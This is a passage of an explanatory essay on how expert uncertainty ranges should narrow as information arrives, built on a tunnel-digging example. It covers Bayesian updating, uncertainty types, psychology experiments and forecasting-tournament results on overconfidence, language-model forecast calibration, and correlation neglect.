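# Narrowing ranges and false certainty: how to track an expert estimate as information arrives

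## What a stated range claims and when it should narrow

Elicitation means using a set procedure to ask people what they believe about an unknown quantity and how unsure they are. Organisations use it when they need a number that nobody can look up. O'Hagan describes an example in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). In 2014, five health experts spent a day estimating for the British government how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Experts in such exercises usually give a range as well as a best estimate, and a wider range means more doubt.

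Often the organisation asks the experts again some months later, and the new range is usually narrower. The experts can arrive at the same narrower range whether they have learned something that justifies it or have only grown more confident through familiarity with the question or hearing one another agree.

Suppose a city plans a tunnel, and a panel of engineers and geologists estimates how many months the digging will take. Each dated occasion on which the panel states its range is called a round. In the first round, the panel gives an 80% range of 20 to 60 months, which means it sees an 80% chance that the digging time will fall within that range. For simplicity, assume the other 20% splits evenly, with a 10% chance that the digging takes less than 20 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 60. The panel's best estimate is the midpoint, 40 months.

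One tunnel is not enough to judge whether that range was right or wrong. If the digging takes 70 months, the range has missed, but 80% ranges should miss one time in five. A fair test needs a set of ranges and their hit rate, which is the share that contain the true value. A panel is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 in every 100 of its 80% ranges are hits. Even then, a small set proves little, because a perfectly calibrated panel gets six or fewer hits from ten 80% ranges about 12% of the time.

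Overprecision means stating ranges too narrow for the confidence attached to them, and psychologists have often found it. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that when people give 90% ranges for facts such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the right answer. O'Hagan suspects that some of this shortfall comes from the questions, since researchers may pick facts because the answers are surprising. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023), Soll, Palley and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing questions at random, such as ones about household incomes in a randomly chosen American city. Their 594 participants still stated confidence about 10 percentage points above their accuracy. That gap is much smaller than the one Moore and Healy report, but these participants answered differently, by spreading probability over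 ready-made categories.

The person who states a range may also attach less meaning to its percentage than the reader does. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% confident they would not exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" they would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small class, but the result is a reason to use 80% ranges, because they should miss the true value often enough that people would notice if they didn't.

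### One correct update

Calculating how much new information should narrow the panel's range requires a measure of width that is easy to calculate with. The usual choice is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the panel's belief follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the middle 80% lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the midpoint. The half-width is 20 months, so the standard deviation is 20 / 1.28, or about 15.6 months, and the variance is about 244.

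Now a contractor who has had no contact with the panel drills test bores and estimates 52 months. Suppose the errors of this method also have a standard deviation of 15.6 months. Write *m* and *V* for the midpoint and variance of the panel's belief, *x* for the contractor's reading and *E* for the variance of its error. The correct update is then:

new variance = 1 / (1/*V* + 1/*E*)

new midpoint = (*m*/*V* + *x*/*E*) / (1/*V* + 1/*E*)

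The precision of the belief is 1/*V*. *Posterior variance* (Cook, 2026) describes the new midpoint as an average of the old midpoint and the data, weighted by their precisions. Here the two precisions are equal, so the midpoint moves halfway to the reading, from 40 to 46 months, and the variance halves. The standard deviation falls only by a factor of the square root of two, to 11.0 months, which shrinks the half-width from 20 to about 14. The new 80% range runs from 32 to 60 months. Its upper end has not moved, so a panel may still have to report the same bad case as before, even after learning something real.

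The midpoint moves only part of the way to the reading because the reading contains error. Moore and Healy use the same formula for a student guessing at a quiz score. A student with a surprisingly strong feeling of success should discount it, since part of the feeling is probably luck. Worse data should be discounted more heavily, and *Learning with Confidence* (2025) states that an observation in which one has no confidence should not change one's beliefs at all. The table shows what the panel should do with a reading of 52 months from surveys of different quality.

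| Standard deviation of the survey's error | How far the midpoint moves towards 52 | New half-width | New 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 months | four fifths | 8.9 months | 41 to 59 |
| 15.6 months | half | 14.1 months | 32 to 60 |
| 31.2 months | one fifth | 17.9 months | 25 to 60 |
| 46.8 months | one tenth | 19.0 months | 22 to 60 |

A survey with three times the panel's error reduces the half-width by one month. These calculations also assume that the survey's errors are independent of the panel's. If the contractor had copied the panel's figures, their agreement would be no reason to narrow the range.

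People do not do this weighing by instinct. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed subjects a grid of 100 black and white squares, then gave them a hint about the colour of one randomly drawn square that was 60% or 80% reliable. The hint should move a belief most when the grid is half black and half white, but subjects were insensitive to the mix of colours. They held on harder to their first belief after viewing the grid for up to 30 seconds than after a quarter of a second, although in theory the extra confidence should not have changed the average update.

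### What no survey can remove

The calculation so far treats all of the panel's doubt as ignorance that surveys can reduce, but some of it is irreducible. Engineers call the reducible part *epistemic* uncertainty and the irreducible part *aleatory*. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) attributes epistemic uncertainty to the observer's knowledge, which can improve, and aleatory uncertainty to the structure's natural variation, which stays the same however much data anyone collects. Drilling can reduce the panel's doubt about the rock under the hill, but not about the breakdowns of the second winter, which have not happened yet.

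Suppose chance events such as breakdowns and storms contribute a standard deviation of 6 months. Variances of independent sources add, so 36 of the panel's variance of 244 comes from chance and 208 from ignorance of the ground. A perfect survey of the ground would remove the 208 and still leave a half-width of 7.7 months. If the panel instead receives ten independent surveys, each as informative about the ground as everything it knew at the start, the variance from ignorance falls to an eleventh of 208, about 19. Adding back the 36 gives a correct half-width of 9.5 months. A panel that mistakenly divides the whole 244 by eleven will report 6.0 months, which is narrower than even perfect knowledge of the ground would allow.

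Soll and colleagues found people making the opposite omission, allowing for chance but not for their own ignorance. One of their questions concerned the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. A good answer has to be spread more widely than the real variation among workers, because the person answering does not know exactly what that variation is. On a scale of concentration from 0 (probability spread evenly over all the categories) to 1 (all of it in one), the real distributions averaged 0.404 and the participants' answers 0.435. Given what the participants knew, 0.238 would have been right. When the researchers told some participants the true median, their answers became more accurate but hardly changed in concentration, so calibration improved.

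The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a matter of convenience. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, so an engineer with a drilling budget may draw the line differently from one without. The two kinds also mix. Li and colleagues point out that wind on a building is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post written largely with language models in mind, goes further and argues that a strict two-way split harms many practical tasks. A rough split is enough for the tunnel panel, which has to decide which of its doubts the next survey could remove and keep the rest in its range.

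### When a correct update widens the range

In the normal calculation, the variance falls by the same amount whatever the reading, as Cook (2026) explains in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* This is convenient but sometimes gives absurd results. If the contractor's survey had given 130 months, the formula would have produced a narrow range of 71 to 99 months, which contains neither the panel's old best estimate nor the new reading. A sensible panel would suspect that it had misjudged the ground or the survey, and would be less sure than before.

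Other models leave room for that response. Take the share of ten-metre sections in which the boring machine jams. A common way to describe a belief about such a failure rate is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose two parameters behave much like counts of failures and successes. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and its variance is

*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)).

Suppose the panel's belief about the jam rate follows Beta(1,19), which is what someone would believe after starting with all rates equally likely and then seeing 18 sections pass without a jam. The mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points. The machine then jams in the next section. Under the updating rule in Breheny's lecture notes on Bayesian modelling, the panel adds one to the count of failures, which gives Beta(2,19). The mean rises to 9.5% and the standard deviation to 6.3 percentage points.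 The 80% range, which ran from 0.6% to 11.4%, now runs from 2.7% to 18.1%. The range has widened even though the panel has more data and updated correctly.

Only a surprising observation increases the variance. Cook proves that one more observed failure must reduce the variance whenever *b* is no more than twice *a*, but here *b* is nineteen times *a*, so that result does not apply. Specialists get this wrong too. Gelman (2011), in *Adding more information can make the variance go up (depending on your model)*, listed the binomial model, used in the jam example, among those in which the variance can only fall. A reader replied with a counter-example in which all rates are equally likely at the start and three successes are followed by three failures. The variance rises from 2/75 after the third observation to 2/72 after the sixth.

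A comment by Jonathan Rougier under Cook's post may give the most useful explanation for a tunnel. Someone who is 99% sure of one account of the world, in which the quantity varies little, and gives 1% to another, in which it varies a lot, will start with a narrow range. If they then observe something that fits only the second account, they shift their belief to it and the range widens. A panel that was nearly certain of solid rock is in this position when the tunnel strikes water. The panel may well be better off less certain, since, as Cook notes in *Learning is not the same as gaining information* (2008), a person whose first belief was wrong comes closer to the truth by growing less confident of it.

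### Why learning should narrow a range on average

People nevertheless expect to grow more confident as they learn, and on average they are right. Gelman writes that the variance can rise in a particular case but falls in expectation as information comes in. Before the boring machine enters the next section, for example, the panel gives a jam a 5% chance. If there is no jam, the standard deviation falls from 0.0476 to 0.0454. If there is one, it rises to 0.0626. Weighting the two outcomes by 95% and 5%, the average variance falls from 0.00226 to 0.00215, because the small narrowing is much more likely than the large widening. This average fall in variance exactly equals the average squared change in the estimate, so one can test whether ranges narrow by the right amount by comparing the two.

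The argument holds only if the information is valid and the panel weights it correctly. A survey of the wrong hillside would shrink the range just as much as a survey of the right one. If a survey has an error of 31.2 months but the panel treats it as 15.6, the panel will cut its half-width to 14 months when the evidence supports cutting it only to 18. The starting belief also matters, because the 5% in the calculation above is the panel's own figure. If sections actually jam one time in five, the average variance after the next section rises to 0.00243, and someone who knew the true rate would expect a panel that updates correctly to become less sure.

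Learning tends to narrow ranges, but a narrower range is poor evidence of learning, since a panel can also produce one by meeting more often. Anyone can run the update formula in reverse to calculate how much new information the narrowing would require. Suppose the tunnel panel returns with a range of 30 to 50 months, half as wide as before. Its variance is then a quarter of what it was. In the normal model, that reduction takes three independent surveys, each as informative as everything the panel knew at the start. The panel may have them, but whoever receives the new range should ask what the panel learned and whether it was enough to justify the change.

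## Does more information raise confidence faster than accuracy?

A city that receives a narrower range for its tunnel must wait years to learn whether the panel was right to be more confident. Psychologists can find out sooner by using questions whose answers they already know. They give people information in stages or in different amounts, ask for their predictions and how confident they are, and compare both with the correct answers. In several well-known experiments, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, but both rose in a much larger study of real forecasts.

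In most of this research, people chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, rather than giving a range. Accuracy is the share of answers that were right, confidence is the average stated probability, and overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy.

A range implies probabilities of this kind. In the normal model, the tunnel panel's first range of 20 to 60 months implies a 74% chance that the digging takes less than 50 months. Narrowing the range to 30 to 50 months raises that chance to 90%. But confidence in a choice can also rise when the range doesn't narrow. If the panel kept its range 40 months wide and moved the midpoint from 40 to 36 months, the chance would rise from 74% to 82%. Experiments on choices are therefore only indirect evidence about ranges.

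### Experiments in which confidence outran accuracy

In a much-repeated example, the psychologist Paul Slovic recruited eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past records. Each handicapper picked the 5, then the 10, 20 and 40 most useful facts from a list of 88 that such records contain. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, from which Slovic had removed anything that would identify the horses. They predicted each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse, and each time stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

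With five facts, the eight handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time, according to *Additional information*, a chapter on jasoncollins.blog. Each race had ten horses, so they did better than the 10% expected by chance, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with all forty, but confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%. As the facts accumulated, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three did not change, but all eight became more confident.

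This is weak evidence for a general rule. The source is Slovic (1973), *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk rather than a journal article. Slovic calls the project one "we are currently conducting" and expects its results to carry over to other fields, in a passage quoted in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020). Later information also had little chance to improve accuracy, because the handicappers had already received the facts they valued most. And since they judged every race four times, some of the extra confidence may have come from returning to the same race rather than from the new facts. A panel that meets often may likewise become more confident by revisiting the same estimate.

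In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had clinicians read a patient's case in stages. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept growing as they learned more about the patient's life. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies of judgements about football in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The researchers suggest that people do not allow for the limits on how much information they can use well.

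Extra information can even make predictions worse. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games. Everyone saw statistics such as the halftime score and the teams' win records, and half also saw the teams' names. The names made predictions less accurate, because people relied less on the statistics and favoured familiar teams against the odds. Yet basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed that the names had helped them. When people bet real money, fans who knew the names earned less and still believed that the names were useful. A tunnel panel could make the same mistake if it learned which firm would do the digging and then gave less weight to the drilling results.

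### When the information is useful

These results may not mean that any information raises confidence, regardless of its quality. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) expected people who studied a few solved examples of an impossible task to become overconfident about new cases, but they failed to show this.

In their first experiment, people spent five minutes studying ten samples of handwriting, five by Americans and five by Europeans. The samples were labelled with the correct continent for some participants but not for others. Everyone then classified ten new samples and stated how likely each answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. Later experiments used the same plan for other tasks. People used seven signs to judge whether an ulcer was malignant, a price chart to judge whether a share would rise or fall, and 26 facts about each horse to judge which of three had won.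 They also judged whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia. Each group had between 22 and 47 members.

| Task | Accuracy without solved examples | Confidence without them | Accuracy with solved examples | Confidence with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 64.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Ulcers | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 70.2% |
| Share prices | 44.0% | 67.1% | 49.3% | 64.3% |
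| Horse races (three horses) | 39.1% | 65.1% | 41.5% | 60.3% |
| Children's drawings | 52.3% | 67.7% | 54.1% | 66.7% |
| Drawings, with a warning that the task might be impossible | 45.6% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 63.1% |

To the researchers' disappointment, people could learn the handwriting and ulcer tasks. The solved examples raised accuracy by 24 and 18 percentage points but confidence by only 10, so people who had learned ended up slightly underconfident. On share prices, horse races and the first set of drawings, the examples taught people little or nothing and did not raise their confidence.

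People were overconfident on those tasks because they started out overconfident. Without solved examples, average confidence stayed between 60% and 68% on every task. Even the explicit warning lowered it by only about five percentage points, and only 6 of the 76 people warned took up the offer to answer 50% throughout.

A final experiment, with 333 people, varied how much they studied. Those who went straight to the handwriting test were right 57% of the time and 64% confident. Those who first saw two solved samples were right 63% of the time and 71% confident. In the original experiment, ten solved samples had brought accuracy to 77% and confidence to about 75%. So two samples produced more than half of the confidence gain seen with ten, but less than a third of the accuracy gain. The groups were small and contained different people, so the exact shares are uncertain. But across all these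 tasks, confidence changed much less than accuracy, which suggests that people were poor at judging how useful their information was. This can leave them overconfident when information helps little and underconfident when it helps a lot.

### A new statistic at the racetrack

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom see how a single piece of information affects confidence. An exception came in April 1992, when the *Daily Racing Form*, the main source of data for American bettors, began to print the Beyer Speed Figure. This number summarises how fast a horse has run in past races and makes horses easy to compare. *Public Information and Capital Flows* (2021), by Karthik Balakrishnan and Darren Bernard on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares races in which most of the horses could have a speed figure with races in which they could not. After the figure was introduced, betting grew in the first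 group relative to the second, but the researchers found no significant change in the betting market's efficiency.

The work appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025, with Kristina Rennekamp and Blake Steenhoven as co-authors. *Betting on Knowledge*, from the Foster School of Business, explains that the speed figure did help predict winners. But a racetrack takes a fixed share of every bet and the winners divide the rest, so information helps only those who use it better than other bettors do. People bet more, so they lost more. The effect was concentrated at weekends, when casual bettors come to the track, and it faded after about two years, perhaps because people noticed their losses. The team then ran a trivia experiment. They removed two wrong answers from each question but paid participants only for beating the average. Participants became more confident and wagered more,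 although they had gained no advantage over each other.

The researchers inferred the racetrack bettors' confidence from the money bet, rather than by asking them. In 2021, they favoured the explanation that information gives gamblers a false sense of control, but in later work they attributed the effect to people's belief that they are better than average. Believing that one can beat other bettors is also different from stating too narrow a range. The finding that the effect faded may be more useful to a panel. Bettors learn within minutes whether they have won, but the tunnel panel may get no comparable correction until the digging is over.

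### Experts' ranges

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, measured ranges directly. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half of the questions concerned the university and half the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and inexperienced on the other. Participants gave a 90% range for each answer, with instructions to expect about four misses.

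The experts gave narrower ranges than the novices, with midpoints closer to the truth. The narrower ranges made misses more likely, but the more accurate midpoints offset this, so both groups had about the same hit rate and were about equally overconfident.

The tunnel panel could behave in the same way. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 15.6 months, which would justify an 80% range 40 months wide, but it states a range of only 20 months. That range would contain the truth about 48% of the time. If the panel then learned enough to halve its errors, and halved its range to 10 months, the hit rate would still be 48%. The new information would justify the narrowing, but the range would be too narrow both before and after. A hit rate that stays below 80% therefore does not show that confidence has grown faster than knowledge.

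McKenzie and his colleagues compared different people rather than the same people before and after learning something, so their result is only a guide to what happens between rounds. Earlier studies they review also disagree. In one, currency experts' 90% ranges for exchange rates a day or a week ahead were no narrower than those of knowledgeable novices, and both groups had hit rates between 40% and 56%. Professional auditors did far better on account balances. Their 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. They were working on familiar material, but the researchers had also trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so expertise may not explain the result.

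In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues found that both experts and novices correctly predicted that experts' ranges would be narrower and better centred than novices'. But both groups also wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident.

### The forecasting tournament

The main evidence against the idea that confidence generally rises faster than accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. A typical question was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Forecasters assigned a probability to every possible outcome and could revise it as often as they liked until the question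 closed. The researchers treated the highest of these probabilities as the forecaster's confidence and measured accuracy by how often that outcome occurred.

In the first month, average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy was 57.0%. In the last month of the third year, confidence was 76.4% and accuracy was 76.1%. Over the whole tournament, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while a review of earlier research had put the usual gap at 9 points. The analysis left out the "superforecasters", an elite group selected for accuracy, so their skill does not explain the result.

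The monthly figures alone could mislead, because the questions changed over the three years and some were easier than others. So the researchers also followed confidence and accuracy within each question as its closing date approached. Both rose steadily. The forecasters were slightly overconfident throughout, but unlike Slovic's handicappers, they did not become more overconfident as they learned more.

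The forecasts were good on average, but some were poor. In 7.8% of cases, or about 38,600 forecasts, the forecaster was completely certain, yet these came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence did better, coming true 90% of the time. People who made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened had the worst results. A panel that gives 80% ranges is also expressing high confidence, since it is 90% sure that the digging will not run past the upper end.

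### What the tournament did differently

The most important difference between the handicappers and the tournament forecasters may be the information they received. The handicappers' later facts added little, but the forecasters could follow the news, and the passage of time often helped them. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each day without a vote left less time for one, so by 29 September a forecaster could be almost certain of the answer with little skill. Confidence should rise in such a case, and accuracy will rise with it. A tunnel estimate behaves this way near the end of the digging, when few metres remain, but may not in the years before work begins.

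The forecasters also had reasons to be careful. They knew the researchers would grade them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome. This score rewards people for stating what they really believe. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters saw their average scores and rankings, updated each time another question closed. The answer form made them consider every outcome, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

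The forecasters had volunteered, about a quarter had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on research for modest pay. They could also skip questions on which they expected to do badly. This makes them more like a diligent professional panel than like students in a laboratory, but other experts might not do as well. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier long-term study by Philip Tetlock in which political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own field.

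The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to test the effects of training and teamwork. Half took an hour of online training before they began. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence, and included a quiz with feedback. Separately, half worked alone and half joined online teams of about 15.

| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
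|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mainly by lowering their confidence, and the effect lasted throughout the forecasting year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. Untrained teams' overconfidence was not statistically distinguishable from that of untrained people working alone. Unlike most committees, the teams were made up of strangers who never met in person and did not have to agree on a forecast. The researchers suspect that this freed them from pressure to avoid conflict. A tunnel panel of colleagues who must agree on one range may not get the same benefit.

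It is harder to say how much the scores and feedback contributed. Even people who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, so something else about the tournament must have helped. The researchers suspect that feedback mattered, but forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question didn't do noticeably better either.

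### Language models as forecasters

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) reports a similar test of language models. It uses 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item, and compares how far each model changed its probability after the news with how far human forecasters on the website Metaculus changed theirs. The models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they generally changed their forecasts too little. The direction of the 8-billion-parameter model's changes matched the humans' 34% of the time when it received only the latest news item, and 30% of the time when it received all the news since the question had opened. However, the test treats the human forecast as correct, so a model would score lower for disagreeing with people who later proved wrong.

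*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' forecasts with actual outcomes. The team trained a model to search the web, record its evidence and a probability, and then search again. Its Brier scores generally improved between the first record and the last, so the extra evidence helped. But on 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right on only 79% of the forecasts it made with more than 80% confidence. The market was right on 95% of its own forecasts above that level. The trained model was right on all 26 forecasts it made with more than 90% confidence, perhaps because its training penalised changes in probability that the evidence did not support. Across the two studies, some models were overconfident and others made poor use of extra news. Neither study showed the handicappers'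 pattern, in which a forecaster grows more confident as information arrives but no more accurate.

### How general the tendency is

*Additional information* calls it "the general pattern" that confidence rises faster than accuracy. This fairly summarizes the experiments by Oskamp, Slovic, Hall and Tsai, but it is too strong for information of every kind. In Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments, worthless examples did not raise confidence, and useful ones raised accuracy more than confidence. In the tournament, confidence and accuracy rose by similar amounts for three years. All of these results are consistent with people adjusting their confidence only roughly to the value of what they learn. They are most likely to become too confident when new information looks relevant but adds little, and when they don't soon learn of their mistakes.

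The tunnel panel faces both dangers in its early rounds. Its members may read many reports that repeat what they already knew, and they will not learn the true digging time for years. A range that halves at that stage is more suspect than one that halves once most of the tunnel is dug and the panel can compare its earlier estimates with the machine's actual progress. Moore and colleagues are cautious about their own result for a similar reason. They write that people are rarely asked to make forecasts that anyone can score, and even more rarely get prompt, clear feedback.

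## Why weak or repeated evidence makes ranges too narrow

If people adjust their confidence only roughly to the value of what they learn, they will go wrong most often when that value is hard to judge. A tunnel panel can easily see how many months a survey predicts, but it has more trouble judging how reliable the survey is, or whether this month's report relies on the same test bores as last month's. Psychologists and economists have identified several errors of this kind, all of which can make a range too narrow, though some can also make it too wide.

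### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people respond more to the strength of evidence than to its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, for example how warm a letter of recommendation is. Weight is how reliable the evidence is, for example how credible the letter's writer is. In a survey, strength is the share of results that point one way, and weight is the number of results.

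Suppose the tunnel panel thinks the hill is equally likely to be sound rock, where 60% of test bores come up clean, or broken rock, where 40% do. Each clean bore multiplies the odds of sound rock by 1.5, and each bad bore divides them by 1.5. Three clean bores out of three should make the panel 77% sure of sound rock. Ten out of 17 should make it just as sure, because the clean bores also outnumber the bad ones by three. Thirty out of 50 should make it 98% sure. Someone who looks mainly at the proportions will be most impressed by three out of three, although 30 out of 50 is much stronger evidence.

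*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes experiments on problems like this. People overestimated the probability when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and less extreme. The same bias may explain two older findings that seem to conflict. In psychologist Ward Edwards's experiments, people who saw large samples of moderate strength changed their beliefs too little. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that researchers were too confident that results from small samples would hold up in a repeat study.

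The pattern also appeared when people predicted behaviour. Participants predicted how they and someone they had just met briefly would play a series of games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They were overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same project, suggests that people compare the arguments for and against each possibility without considering how much evidence supports those arguments. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the idea in laboratory markets and found that strength and weight affected trading, prices and wealth as well as confidence.

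As Tversky concedes, people can seldom neatly separate how striking real evidence is from how reliable it is. A geologist's warning about one dramatic fault is striking, but it has no sample size to show how reliable it is. The bias would also lead a panel to narrow its range too little after a large survey with an unremarkable result, so it cannot explain a general tendency to narrow too much.

### Weak signals

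Griffin and Tversky's account concerns the balance between strength and weight. Researchers have separately studied how well people judge the value of a single piece of evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested this with two decks of cards, one green and one purple. In the main version, the share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. A computer chose a deck at random, and participants, who knew both shares, saw one card from it and stated the chance that the card came from each deck.

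The correct answer is easy to calculate because both decks are equally likely at the start. If the green deck is 51% diamonds and the purple deck 49%, a diamond should raise the chance of green from 50% to 51%. If the shares are 90% and 10%, a diamond should raise the chance to 90%. The researchers used 16 levels of informativeness, from just above 50% to about 95%, and analysed the answers of 500 people.

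People inferred too much from cards worth less than 60% and too little from cards worth more than about 67%. The researchers estimate that the switch comes at 64%. They measure the strength of a card worth *p* as *S* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and find that people act as if the strength were

0.88 × *S*^0.76.

By this formula, people treat a 90% card as if it were worth 83%, and a 51% card as if it were worth 51.9%. The second error is less than one percentage point, but it nearly doubles the card's effect on belief. The researchers propose that people have only a vague sense of how informative a signal is, so they treat every signal as closer to a typical one than it is.

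Small errors like this can add up. Suppose the panel starts out 50% sure that the digging will take more than 40 months, then receives 20 independent pieces of news, each worth 51% and all pointing to a longer dig. It should end up 69% sure. If it overreacts to each piece as the formula predicts, it will be 82% sure. The true effect may be smaller, because people in the experiment gave three cards less weight than one card that justified the same belief. But they always saw the single cards first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

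When weak news points both ways, overreaction makes the estimate swing back and forth. Augenblick and colleagues looked for such swings in over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They compared movement (the sum of squared changes in an estimate) with uncertainty reduction (the fall in its variance), which should match on average. In both markets, movement was too large while the outcome was distant and too small near the end. For options, the excess appeared months ahead, when the news resolved very little uncertainty, and the pattern reversed about two weeks before expiry. This evidence is less direct than the card experiment, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news. But it suggests that the bias can persist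 when people have real money at stake.

Most older experiments found that people react too little to evidence. The new result need not contradict them, because none of the over 500 experimental conditions listed in a survey of that work used a signal weaker than 60%. Chan and colleagues found no overreaction to either their 60% or their 80% hints. When people had only glimpsed the grid, they gave the weaker hint about 63% of the weight it deserved and the stronger one about 33%. They underweighted the weaker hint less, but neither hint would have made a range too narrow. Practice also helps. The excess weight on weak signals shrank steadily over the twelve rounds of the card experiment, though a panel that meets twice a year gets much less practice.

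The same misjudgement affects which evidence people seek. In another part of the card experiment, participants could buy up to three cards. When cards were worth 55%, most people bought at least one, even though it cost more than it could earn them. When cards were worth 73%, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% of people bought fewer. A panel with these habits would commission too many weak surveys and too few good ones.

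### Reports that share their errors

So far, each piece of evidence has been independent of the others, but reports on a tunnel rarely are. Ten consultants may interview different people and word their reports differently, but if they all start from the same geological map, an error in the map will push all their estimates in the same direction.

Suppose each of *n* reports has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two reports have correlation *r*. If the map accounts for half of each report's error variance, for example, *r* is 0.5. The variance of the sum of the errors is *ns*² plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² for the overlap between reports. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

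*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the variance of the average of ten reports is 0.1*s*². If *r* is 0.5, the variance is 0.55*s*². The table shows what happens when a panel averages ten reports and sets an 80% range as if their errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Independent reports that would be worth as much | Actual hit rate of the "80%" range |
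|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10*s*² | 10 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.19*s*² | 5.3 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.33*s*² | 3.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.55*s*² | 1.8 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.78*s*² | 1.3 | 35% |

If the errors in ten reports have a correlation of only 0.1, which nobody would notice by reading the reports, the variance of their average is nearly double what it would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the ten reports are less informative than two independent ones. Adding more reports hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below 0.5*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of each report's error. If *s* is 15.6 months and the ten reports average 46 months, a panel that assumes independence will state a range of 40 to 52 months, but the correct range at a correlation of 0.5 is 31 to 61 months.

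The ten reports will also look more reliable than they are, because errors they all share do not make them disagree. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance among the reports is typically only half of *s*². A panel that estimates each report's error from this variance will narrow its range further, and the hit rate will fall to about 30%.

Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent *correlation neglect*. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), and Chan and colleagues list it among the more prominent errors that laboratory experiments have documented.

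*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage shared errors can do in a group. The researchers put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate the temperature of a room 25 times. A thermometer showed the true value in every round, but participants had been warned that it might be unreliable. From the second round, they also saw one another's previous estimates. Some groups saw the exact estimates. In others, a computer altered each estimate by up to five degrees. It did this either separately for each reader or once, before anyone read the estimate. In the second case, several people could see the same wrong number.

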